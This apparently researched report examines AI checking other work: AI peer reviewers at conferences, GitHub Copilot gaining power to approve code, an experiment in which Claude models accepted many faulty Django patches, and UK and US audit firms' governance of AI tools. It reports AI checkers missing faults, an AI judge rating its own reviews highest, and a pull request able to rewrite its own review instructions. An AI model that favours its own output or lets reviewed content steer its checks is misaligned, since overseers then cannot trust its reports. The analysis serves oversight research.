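The full system missed 36% of the planted weaknesses, including nearly a quarter of the errors in correctness. It was worst at judging significance, and survey respondents made the same complaint about the real reviews. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the planted weaknesses of that type, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

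Human reviewers took no part in this test, and they might have missed more than 36% of the weaknesses. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. The benchmark didn't count wrong criticisms, so it has no false alarm rate. An AI model both planted the weaknesses and judged whether the reviews had found them, so the figures also depend on how well it did those two tasks.

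Even so, AAAI knew far more about its AI reviewer than ICML could know about its reviewers' chatbots. It knew which model had written each review and kept records of every stage. Area chairs could see which review came from AI and discount it if they distrusted it. When a reviewer privately asks a chatbot for an opinion and submits it as their own, the area chair counts it as a human judgement, even though an AI check has replaced the human one. The private check may also be weaker, since a busy reviewer is more likely to type one simple prompt than to build a system with several stages.

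A conference can also provide the AI tool and record how reviewers use it. NeurIPS planned a 2026 experiment that randomly assigns consenting reviewers, paper by paper, to work without AI, with a chatbot and little guidance, or with a chatbot and more structured guidance. The conference logs every exchange with the chatbot, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each came from. The logs should show what reviewers ask AI to do, but the area chairs' assessments will still be opinions about quality.

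### How good are AI reviews?

Fichtl and colleagues found other weaknesses at ICLR besides inflated scores. Llama tended to praise papers even when nobody had asked for a recommendation. It used phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of its 50 ICLR reviews, compared with only 44 of 192 human reviews.

GPT-5 did better, partly because it wrote more. Its ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words and typically made 36 separate points, compared with 454 words and 11 points for human reviewers. It covered 52% of the human reviewers' combined criticisms, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of the criticisms made by the others. Most of GPT-5's advantage disappeared when Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of criticisms. Coverage was lower at the journal *Nature Communications*, at 33% for GPT-5 and 14% for human reviewers.

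GPT-5 also made many criticisms that no human reviewer had made. Some may point to real faults the reviewers missed and others may be false alarms, so someone has to check each one. Fichtl and colleagues suggest that reviewers form their own opinion before looking at the AI's list.

Having an AI system rate the reviews didn't settle how good they were. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the ICLR reviews out of seven, and it gave its own reviews an average of 6.7, Qwen's 5.8 and the human ones 3.5. It rated Qwen's reviews above the human ones even though Qwen's scores for the papers had hardly distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones.

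Newer models do better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews with those of well-paid experts who had reviewed 124 draft papers for a Harvard service. An AI judge from a different company preferred Claude's reviews on every criterion, and former journal editors preferred them too. Claude made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and invented no sources. However, the service asks reviewers to help authors improve a draft, and tells them not to focus on whether a particular journal should publish it. The study is therefore strong evidence that AI can give good feedback, but it doesn't test how well AI would judge which papers a journal should accept.

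King and Worthington also cite two recent comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. In the other, editors at a cardiology journal who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria. The quality of an AI review evidently depends on the model, the instructions and the kind of paper, so a journal can't assume that its reviewers' chatbots work as well as the best system in a published test.

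### Do authors follow their own rules any better?

Authors often ignore the rules too. BMJ Group, a medical publisher, began requiring authors to disclose AI use in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, measured the 5.7% disclosure rate that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, using data from the group's journals between then and November. Most of the authors who disclosed AI use said they had used it to improve their writing.

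*Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), the version of the study published in *JAMA*, widens the range of AI use found in surveys from 50–76% to 28–76%. Someone who uses AI in their research may not have used it for a particular manuscript, so not all of the gap between use and disclosure is rule-breaking.

Evidence from the papers themselves avoids this problem, although methods for detecting AI text are imperfect. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* reports that, in He and Bu's study, one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it. Authors were no more likely to disclose AI use at journals that required disclosure.

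The JAMA Network journals asked both authors and reviewers whether they had used AI. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts, with the monthly rate rising from 1.6% to 4.2% between September 2023 and May 2025. Reviewers declared it less often, but they also had more reason not to, because they would have been admitting to something the journals' guidance forbade.

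AI conferences have started to punish authors as well as reviewers. ICLR requires both to disclose AI use and holds both responsible for any falsehoods the AI introduces. It also said it would reject papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it. NeurIPS required people to write a substantial part of the final text of each paper in its 2026 position paper track. It rejected some submissions outright and asked for evidence that people had done enough of the work on another 123, or 12.7%.

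## Who may approve code when an AI wrote it and an AI reviewed it?

On GitHub, the people who run a project decide who may approve its code. Since 1 September 2026 they have been able to let Copilot, GitHub's AI system, give an approval that a code change needs before anyone can merge it. They don't have to find out first how often Copilot approves faulty code.

Approval rules are easier to enforce in software than in peer review. A journal can ask its reviewers not to use a chatbot, but GitHub can block a merge until the right account has approved it. Requiring that approval does not ensure that the code was reviewed well.

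### When does a change need approval?

A software project keeps its code in a repository, and developers work on separate versions of the code called branches. A pull request usually asks to merge one of these into the main branch, from which the team builds its product. An administrator can protect the main branch by requiring each pull request to get a set number of approving reviews, from accounts with permission to change the code, before anyone can merge it.

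GitHub's *About protected branches* says administrators can also require approval from whoever is responsible for the affected files or from someone other than the last person to edit the code, and can cancel approvals when the code changes. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) announces an option to require approvals from a particular team, for example two from the security team for any change to the login code.

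All of these settings are optional, and administrators can bypass them by default. GitHub therefore determines what can count as an approval, while each project decides whether to require approvals and how many.

### How did Copilot go from commenting to approving?

GitHub first had to deal with automated approvals in 2022, before AI agents were opening pull requests. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, runs scripts when something happens in a repository. A developer could use a script to approve their own pull request, meeting the approval requirement without a second person seeing the change. GitHub gave administrators a setting to prevent this, but automated approvals still counted by default because blocking them would have broken some teams' workflows.

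GitHub Copilot's cloud agent can take a task, write the code and open a pull request by itself. If the person who assigned the task could also approve the pull request, only one person would have been involved. In 2025, when the agent was in preview, GitHub didn't let that person approve it at all. Under the later rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, they can approve it, but their approval doesn't count towards the required number of approvals. In effect, the rule treats the person who assigned the task as one of the code's authors.

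In 2025, GitHub held that a person always had to make the final decision. Its *Code review in the age of AI* describes the pull request as a social contract under which "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it". Copilot could review code, but only by leaving comments. In July 2026, GitHub still told users that Copilot's reviews never counted towards the required approvals.

GitHub quickly expanded Copilot's role in code review that summer. On 20 July it released Code Quality, a product that automatically requested a Copilot review of pull requests to the main branch. Customers objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and GitHub (2026) reversed the change in August. Later that month, it removed a limit that had prevented Copilot from reviewing pull requests with more than 300 files or 20,000 lines. It also began giving pull requests from Copilot's own cloud agent full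 automatic reviews instead of the more limited ones they had received before.

Since 1 September, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review has included an assessment of whether the code is ready to approve. This assessment alone doesn't count toward the approval rule. But if administrators turn on Copilot approvals, Copilot can submit an approval that satisfies the rule just as a colleague's would.

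Copilot's ability to approve pull requests is off by default. A company can keep it off everywhere or let the organisations within it decide, and they can leave the choice to the administrators of each repository. Those administrators can also choose which files Copilot may approve. Copilot's approval lapses if anyone later adds code to the pull request.

The limit on files is the most useful of these controls, because it lets a team match Copilot's authority to the damage a mistake could do. A team might let Copilot approve changes to documentation but require a person to approve changes to the payment system.

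### Does anyone have to test Copilot first?

In its announcement, GitHub sets no accuracy threshold and doesn't ask administrators to validate Copilot on their own code. GitHub warns in its documentation that Copilot may miss problems, and advises users to supplement its feedback with a human review. But a team that requires only one approval and accepts Copilot's no longer requires any human review.

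Copilot can therefore add a check or replace one, depending on how many approvals a team requires in GitHub's settings. If a team that required one human approval now requires two, one of them from a person, Copilot adds a check. If the team still requires only one approval, and Copilot can provide it, Copilot replaces the human check.

The July 2026 version of GitHub's *Application card*, which predates Copilot's ability to approve code, describes how the company tests the models behind its Copilot agents. GitHub runs them on benchmark tasks such as fixing bugs, and a review board decides whether to release them. The key metrics include speed, efficiency, the reliability of tool use and the share of tasks completed, which measures how well an AI system produces code. The card gives no corresponding measure for checking, such as the share of faulty changes that Copilot misses. GitHub may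 measure this internally, but the card gives customers no such figure to help them decide whether to turn approvals on.

GitHub doesn't ask for human reviewers' miss rates either, but teams know their colleagues, and different people tend to miss different things. A weakness in Copilot, by contrast, could affect every repository that relies on it.

The feedback GitHub collects also reveals false alarms better than misses. When developers close a Copilot comment, they can mark it "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect", but a fault that Copilot missed has no comment to mark. To estimate the miss rate, a team would have to trace later bugs back to the reviews that missed them, or plant known faults and count how many Copilot finds.

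Customers can't choose the models behind Copilot's reviews, and a team that did run such a test would have to repeat it whenever GitHub changed them. Copilot also takes its review instructions from the branch under review, so a pull request can change the instructions for its own review.

Copilot doesn't review some files, including those that list the outside packages a program depends on. These files matter because a malicious package can do as much harm as malicious code in the project itself. A team that turns on Copilot approvals can use the file limits to make sure a person still approves changes to these files.

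GitHub's documentation also leaves open whether Copilot can approve code that its own cloud agent wrote, because it requires only that "another reviewer" approve the agent's pull requests. If Copilot's code reviewer qualifies, it can give the required approval even though the person who assigned the task can't. That would be odd for a rule meant to ensure independent review, since the two Copilot systems might make the same errors.

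Some teams have written stricter rules. A staff identity team at the UK's Ministry of Justice states that Copilot doesn't replace human code review, security review or testing. Open edX, an open-source education project, tells developers to check Copilot's suggestions before approving a change and holds them responsible for all the code they merge. These rules keep a person involved, but they apply only within each organisation and set no standard for Copilot's accuracy.

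### How often does AI review AI-written code?

AI systems were already reviewing a great deal of AI-written code before Copilot could approve it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found about 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub data from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. At least one AI product reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The 208,145 pull requests mentioned earlier, which the same product wrote and reviewed, make up 7.4% of the 2.8 million.

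The number of AI-written pull requests reviewed by the same product that wrote them rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third. Products differ widely in how often they review their own pull requests, partly because some companies sell a coding agent and a reviewer together. When an AI reviewed a pull request by Copilot, the reviewer was also Copilot about 96% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the figure was under 1%.

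The 8.8% is a rough estimate. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted only AI authors that left a recognisable signature, and they set aside 38% of the candidate pull requests because the evidence was too weak. They also had no data on private repositories, where companies keep much of their code.

AI review is more common in popular projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which are similar to bookmarks. AI took part in reviewing about 35% of these pull requests.

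| Recorded review of AI-written pull requests | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 20,621 | 61% |
| Only AI reviewed | 7,625 | 23% |
| Only people reviewed | 1,316 | 4% |
| AI and people both reviewed | 4,034 | 12% |

AI was the only reviewer for 59% of the pull requests with a recorded review. Of all the pull requests, 84% showed no sign of human review.

Someone may still have looked at the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted only AI reviews. Duma and colleagues also collected human reviews, but they classed every pull request without comments as unreviewed. A maintainer may have read and merged some of these without writing anything, and others may never have been merged.

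A human comment is also weak evidence of a careful check. Duma and colleagues count comments as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. Another 28% of people's comments on the AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix something.

People may be no more likely to neglect AI-written code than other code. In repositories that had both kinds, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of AI-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. But among pull requests with a recorded review, people reviewed 25% of the human-written ones without AI, compared with only 8% of the AI-written ones.

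Neither study reports who approved each change for merging. When the researchers collected their data, a Copilot review could not meet a project's approval requirement. Since September it can, so a count of AI reviews will no longer show whether AI was advising people or deciding for them.

### How many faulty changes would an AI reviewer approve?

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that tested AI reviewers on faults that ordinary tests had missed. The experiment used 90 patches that AI agents had written to resolve reported issues in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct after running stricter tests and inspecting the patches themselves.

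Three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. They could read the whole codebase and write and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the stricter tests. Their instructions were to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

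The last column of the table shows how much of the accepted code would be wrong if 16.7% of the incoming patches were wrong. The 16.7% figure is the share of Django patches that failed the stricter tests after passing the benchmark's own.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Wrong share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 12.5% |
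| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.1% |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 8.8% |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 12.2% |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 11.6% |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 9.7% |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 14.3% |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 13.8% |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 10.3% |

In every setting, the reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, and in most it rejected few of the correct ones. A developer who noticed only the rejections might think the reviewer was very reliable, because its rejections were usually right.

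The last column comes from the earlier formula for the faulty share of accepted work. For Opus at high effort, the miss rate m is 25/55, or about 0.455, and the false alarm rate f is 2/35, or about 0.057. With w = 0.167, 167 of every 1,000 incoming patches are wrong and 833 are correct. Opus accepts about 76 of the wrong ones and 785 of the correct ones:

76 / (76 + 785) ≈ 8.8%

The review reduces the share of wrong patches from 16.7% to 8.8%, but it also rejects 48 correct patches. Haiku at low effort accepts the same 785 correct patches and about 131 wrong ones, so it reduces the share only to 14.3%.

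These reviews would be useful as an added check after the ordinary tests. They are harder to justify as a replacement for human review, because the experiment had no human reviewers, so we can't tell whether people would have caught more. If a worse producer wrote patches that were wrong half the time, about a third of the patches Opus accepted at high effort would be wrong.

More effort helped all three models. Opus did almost as well at medium effort as at high, while Sonnet and Haiku gained more from going from medium to high. At low effort, Opus gave a verdict on 18 of the 90 patches without reasoning first, and it accepted all 18, including six wrong ones. Copilot offers a similar choice between "Lite" and "Balanced" reviews, and GitHub recommends Balanced, the default, for security-sensitive code.

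Most of the wrong patches that one AI reviewer accepted would also have got past a second. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If a team had required both to approve, 21 wrong patches would still have got through, compared with about 13 expected if the two models' mistakes had been unrelated. The models made many of the same mistakes, perhaps because some patches were harder to judge than others.

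Some of the misses were failures of judgement. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the defect in its comments but passed the patch anyway. AI models classified these comments, and nobody checked the classifications. A developer who read the comments might have stopped the merge, but a gate based only on the verdict would let the patch through. Turning Copilot's comments into a formal approval creates the same risk if people stop reading the comments.

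### How far can one trust these figures?

The main doubt is whether all 55 "wrong" patches were wrong. The stricter tests were based on the official fix, which may do more than the original issue asked for. Opus 5.5, acting as a judge, concluded that the issue didn't require the tested behaviour for 32 of the 55 patches and clearly required it for only six. An AI reviewer that accepted one of the 32 may have been right.

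Without those 32 patches, the miss rates are lower but still high. Opus at high effort accepted eight of the remaining 23 patches, or 35%, and Haiku at low effort accepted 17, or 74%. With so few patches, these figures are imprecise, and the advantage of high effort over low is no longer statistically clear for any model. The 16.7% used in the worked example has the same problem, because it comes from the same stricter tests.

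After collecting the reviews, Shen and colleagues also rechecked all the labels under written rules they had agreed on beforehand. They changed 11 labels, some from correct to wrong and others from wrong to correct. The reviewers looked worse under the original labels, accepting at least 55% of the wrong patches at every setting.

Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has an AI review code every time a developer submits it. They have an interest in AI review looking useful, but they conclude that no setting was a strong gate and that AI review should complement tests.

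Django's code is public, and Opus seems to remember much of it. Given only an issue's text, it could reproduce about two-thirds of the lines in the official fix that weren't already in the issue. Remembering a fix didn't make it a better reviewer. At high effort, it accepted 57% of wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix and 31% when it could recall only part. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, although the issues whose fixes it fully recalled may also have been harder to review. Either way, its miss rate on a company's private code could be quite different.

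The experiment doesn't measure Copilot either, which uses GitHub's own mix of models and instructions. It does suggest that testing a reviewer needn't be expensive, since the model fees for the whole experiment were about $51, not counting computing time or the researchers' work. Most teams would find it harder to get reliable labels, because they would have to know which of their past changes were faulty.

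### Do security standards require a second person?

Some security standards call for independent review of code, but the main ones were written before AI systems could approve it. The most specific is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose on businesses that handle card data. Its 2022 version, 4.0, requires businesses to review their custom software for vulnerabilities before release. If they review it manually, the reviewer must be someone who knows about secure coding and did not write the code, and management must approve the result.

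The standard's independence requirement applies only to manual reviews. A business could therefore class an AI reviewer as an automated tool, and the reviewer wouldn't have to be independent of the author. The standard also doesn't define who the author is when AI writes the code. If the author is the AI, the developer who assigned the task could review the result and still comply. GitHub's rule is stricter on this point because it doesn't count that developer's approval.

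SOC 2 is less specific. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criterion on software changes requires the company to test and approve them, but the company designs its own procedure. If its policy requires a second engineer to approve every change, letting Copilot do so instead would break the policy. If the policy allows Copilot's approval, the accountant has to judge whether that is a suitable control, and the criteria don't specify an acceptable miss rate.

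The Secure Software Development Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, comes closest to separating the two roles. Version 1.1, published in 2022, defines code review as a person looking directly at the code, and code analysis as using tools to find problems. An AI reviewer would fall under code analysis. But the framework lets organisations choose either method or both, so it doesn't require a person to look at every change. The framework is also guidance, binding only when a customer or regulator demands it.

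## Is AI used by financial auditors better governed than AI used by the companies they audit?

In the UK, auditors' AI is better governed than companies' AI, at least on paper. UK audit firms must use suitable technology, and their regulator has issued them guidance on AI. Companies are responsible for their accounts mostly under general rules that apply regardless of how they prepare them. In the US, the rules for auditors and companies differ less. Neither country limits how many errors an auditor's AI tool may miss.

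A company's directors and finance staff prepare its accounts, which makes the company the producer. An outside audit firm, the checker, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to affect investors' decisions. Listed companies have to publish audited accounts every year, so the audit works much like a gate. It gives only "reasonable assurance", because auditors usually test a selection of transactions.

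Regulators also check the auditors. Each year, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) in the UK and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the US inspect the files of some finished audits to check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB. This oversight predates AI. By contrast, no outside inspector checks the code reviews of most software teams.

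### How does an audit firm approve an AI tool?

The UK standard ISQM (UK) 1 requires audit firms to obtain, maintain and use appropriate technology. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) certify software that assesses risk or gathers audit evidence. Some of these tools used machine learning to find unusual transactions in a company's full records. The firms were using generative AI only for chatbots and similar help, which the review didn't cover.

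The details varied, but a tool typically went through these steps:

1. Someone in the audit practice proposes the tool. The firm checks whether its international network already has one, and managers approve a business case.
2. The firm builds or buys it. Specialists in audit methods advise on the design, and if the firm is buying, it checks the vendor's controls and data security.
3. A central team tests the tool, for example by comparing its output with the expected output or by reviewing its code. The tool's owner and the methods specialists sign it off.
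4. A few audit teams often try it first, sometimes on lower-risk audits.
5. The firm prepares guidance or training and adds the tool to its list of approved software.
6. When the tool changes, the firm certifies it again. One firm does this at least every three years even if nothing has changed.

A software team can turn on Copilot approvals without going through a certification process like the audit firms', but that process had gaps. Some firms exempted tools that only a few teams used, and some older tools had never been formally certified. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form. The firms also accepted that their process might not cover the particular risks of AI, such as unsuitable training data or results that nobody can explain. They planned to add to it, and the FRC urged them to hurry because auditors were already using AI tools.

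The finding that drew most attention was that, after certification, no firm formally monitored a tool's effect on audit quality. Firms did count how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* reported that one firm had indicators of the tools' contribution to quality, but the FRC's review mentions only a firm with targets for how often teams used certain tools.

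The firms had tested their tools before use, but mainly to check that they worked as their designers intended. A tool could correctly flag every unusual transaction and still miss a fraud that looks ordinary. To validate the tool, a firm would have to know how many real misstatements it misses.

### What did the firms say, and what has changed since?

KPMG replied that quality is hard to quantify. Emily Jefferis, head of audit quality at KPMG UK, called the effect of AI tools a "subjective matter" in *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025), caalley's reprint of a Financial Times report. She said the firm carefully monitored adoption and was close to its aim of giving every auditor AI for every audit. The FRC told the newspaper that firms had begun to modernise their oversight since the review started. The review's findings rest mainly on information the firms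 supplied in 2024.

Jefferis has a point, because undetected misstatements leave no record and a good audit depends on much more than one tool. But a firm could measure part of the effect by planting known errors in test transactions, much as the AAAI conference tested its AI reviewer by planting errors in papers.

The use of AI has grown since then. According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), AI tools that score transactions for risk are increasingly common in the audits it inspects. Some firms now use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the results, though inspectors saw little of this in the past year. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI. It hasn't yet reported whether these firms now measure AI's effect on audit quality.

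Audit firms describe their changes mostly in terms of human oversight. Cohn (2026), in *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight*, reports that PwC has added controls as it uses more AI. CFO Dive reports that EY in the US uses AI to review the quality and consistency of audit files. EY also plans to have AI agents help prepare audit work, while human auditors review it and draw the conclusions. AI would then both produce and check work in the same audit.

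### What does the FRC's guidance ask for?

The FRC published its first guidance on AI together with the 2025 review. *AI in audit* (FRC, 2025) asks firms to keep central records of what a tool does, when auditors should use it and why the firm is confident that it works. The file for each audit should record why the team thought the tool suitable and how it used the results. The FRC (2025) said in its announcement that the guidance adds no new regulatory requirements, and inspectors still judge firms only against the existing standards.

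The guidance includes an invented example in which an AI tool looks for fraud in a retailer's journals, the individual entries in its accounting records. The tool flags some journals because their values are unusual for their description. The auditors find that those values are correct, which suggests that the riskier journals may be others with the same description that the tool didn't flag. They check those too and find that someone recorded the descriptions wrongly but the transactions are genuine. The firm's method requires them to watch for signs that the tool is sorting journals badly. This is one of the few places in the rules so far where someone has to look for a checker's misses as well as its false alarms.

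In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC described its March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI as the first from any audit regulator. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) separates three risks: the tool's output may be faulty, the auditor may misuse a sound output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when the tool works. To reduce the first risk, firms can improve the tool's design, certify it, train staff and have people review its work. The FRC suggests testing ordinary cases, unusual cases and known weaknesses, but it leaves the acceptable number of errors to the firm's professional judgement.

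The FRC gives an example of a tool that chooses which sales contracts an auditor should test. A company can misstate its revenue by recording a sale too early or ignoring a likely refund, so auditors often concentrate on the riskiest contracts. In the example, the tool chooses them in four steps:

1. Software divides each contract into labelled sections so that the tool can cite them.
2. A language model extracts anything that may indicate risk. Some signs are clear-cut, such as a refund clause or a contract longer than a set limit.
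3. The model assesses the less obvious signs, such as whether the company delivers the goods or service over time, using a separate prompt for each.
4. A calculator combines the signs into a risk score. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

By default, nobody checks the model's classification of each contract. The auditor reviews whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, and the model can ask for help when it is unsure. The FRC therefore relies heavily on the tests done before release, calling them a "good proxy" for how well the tool will extract and assess information in use. That holds only if the company's contracts resemble the ones in the tests. The model's ability to ask for help is a weak safeguard on its own, since the FRC also warns that a tool may sound confident when it is wrong. The firm in the example therefore tests whether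 the model asks for help with deliberately ambiguous contracts.

The tool chooses which contracts to test in place of the auditor, and it may choose better. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 contracts have misstated revenue. An auditor who picks 100 to test might miss 35 of the 50 (70%), while a tool that picks 100 might miss 20 (40%). The danger is that the firm thinks the tool misses almost nothing and cuts back its other tests of revenue. The FRC names this kind of overestimate as the main risk to the firm's method.

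In another of the FRC's examples, a language model summarises the minutes of board meetings as an added check, and the auditor still has to read the minutes. The FRC notes that the firm would have tolerated fewer mistakes in the summaries if the auditor didn't have to read the originals.

The FRC is more optimistic about using one language model to review another's work. It says a model can even review its own output meaningfully if it gets a different prompt. That may catch some errors, but in the Django experiment described earlier, two different models accepted many of the same faulty patches. A firm would need to test the two models together to know how much the second review adds.

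Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, reports that the FRC's November 2026 guidance on auditors' independence cautions against passing AI-derived insights to the companies they audit but doesn't ban AI. Like journals' confidentiality rules, this guidance addresses a real problem other than accuracy.

### What is in force in the US?

The main US rules on auditors' technology cover AI tools in the same way as other software. In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards on "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software to analyse electronic information. An auditor who uses software to pick out transactions has to investigate whether they point to misstatements or weak controls. The auditor also has to assess whether electronic information the company received from outside is reliable. The amendments don't require the firm to measure how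 often an AI tool misses a problem. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so they are in force for most companies' 2026 accounts.

The PCAOB's other work on the subject creates no duties yet. Its staff asked firms about generative AI and reported in July 2024 that the firms used it mainly for administration and research. In an open research project, the PCAOB is also considering whether auditors' and companies' use of technology calls for new guidance or standards.

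The PCAOB has also adopted a broader quality control standard, QC 1000, which would require firms to identify and manage risks to audit quality, including those from technology. In 2025 it postponed the standard's effective date to 15 December 2026. In June 2026 it published another quality control proposal, which would take effect only if the PCAOB adopts it and the SEC approves it.

The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). Auditors of private companies mostly follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) instead of the PCAOB's. The AICPA's October guidance covers AI used in company reporting and in the audit itself (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*).

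### What rules cover the companies' own AI?

Companies are using more AI in their reporting, but unevenly, according to research for the FRC described in *FRC study finds cautious, uneven use of AI in UK corporate reporting* (Umesh, 2026). The FRC's annual review found that companies' use of advanced technology has had little effect on audits so far.

US law regulates a public company's accounts and the controls behind them, whatever tools the company uses. The company must keep accurate records, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its financial reports. Managers must also assess every year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls.

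For example, a company might use AI to estimate how many customers won't pay their bills. If the estimate could be badly wrong and other controls probably wouldn't catch the error in time, the company has a "material weakness". It has to disclose the weakness and can't call its controls effective. The rule concerns accuracy and carries penalties, but it doesn't set an acceptable error rate for the AI.

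The SEC requires managers to assess controls against a recognised framework. Most use the one from COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations, and that framework includes controls over technology. COSO has also published advice on managing the risks of AI, but the advice isn't law.

In the UK, directors may approve a company's accounts only if the accounts give a true and fair view of its finances. Under the corporate governance code, for financial years beginning in 2026 or later, the boards of many listed companies must also either declare whether their most important controls worked or explain why they made no declaration.

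A company meets its duties mainly by keeping sound accounts and controls, and an auditor by gathering enough evidence. UK audit firms must also use appropriate technology, and they have detailed guidance on testing AI, so the UK rules are broader for auditors than for the companies they audit. The US comparison is less clear because a large company's managers and auditor both test its controls every year, while the PCAOB inspects only some audits. Neither country has gone as far as bank supervisors, who expect banks to validate their models.

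### Did AI make EY's audits better?

The strongest claim that technology has improved audits comes from EY's US firm. In 2024 the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 28% of the EY audits it inspected. In 2025 it found them in 5%, or three audits, as EY confirms in *Our commitment to audit quality*. A serious deficiency means that the auditor gave its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been right.

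*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports better results for Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. EY called its improvement a "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI.

| Share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
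| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that better audits explain all of this. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), Kramer calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have fallen to between 14% and 17%, but it fell to 8%. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains EY's fall at 1 in 6,000, though strictly that is roughly how often a fall this large would occur if EY's underlying rate hadn't changed. The figure makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits improved or inspections became softer.

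Inspectors are checkers too, so a lower deficiency rate can mean that fewer audits were faulty or that inspectors missed a larger share of the faulty ones. The PCAOB inspected 64 EY audits each year and found 18 deficient in 2024 and 3 in 2025. If the audits hadn't improved and inspectors had caught every faulty one in 2024, they would have had to miss 15 of 18 in 2025.

Kramer thinks political pressure may have softened the results. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate removed that part. The SEC has since replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Kramer also notes that the Big Four's reports all had the same date last year, but this year Deloitte's and KPMG's are dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. One explanation is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. Kramer admits that this involves "piling one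 speculation on top of another", because the process is confidential.

The timing of EY's forecast is evidence that the new board did not remove most of the findings. Bloomberg Government's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reported on 1 October 2025 that EY expected a deficiency rate below 10%, a forecast from the firm's annual audit quality report (2025). Logothetis became chair only in February 2026. A rate below 10% meant at most six deficient audits out of 64, so most of the fall from 18 had apparently happened by the time of the forecast, though the board could have removed a few more findings later. George Botic, the acting chair in 2025, also expected rates to fall again, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Neither forecast rules out the possibility that inspectors had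 already become more lenient by then.

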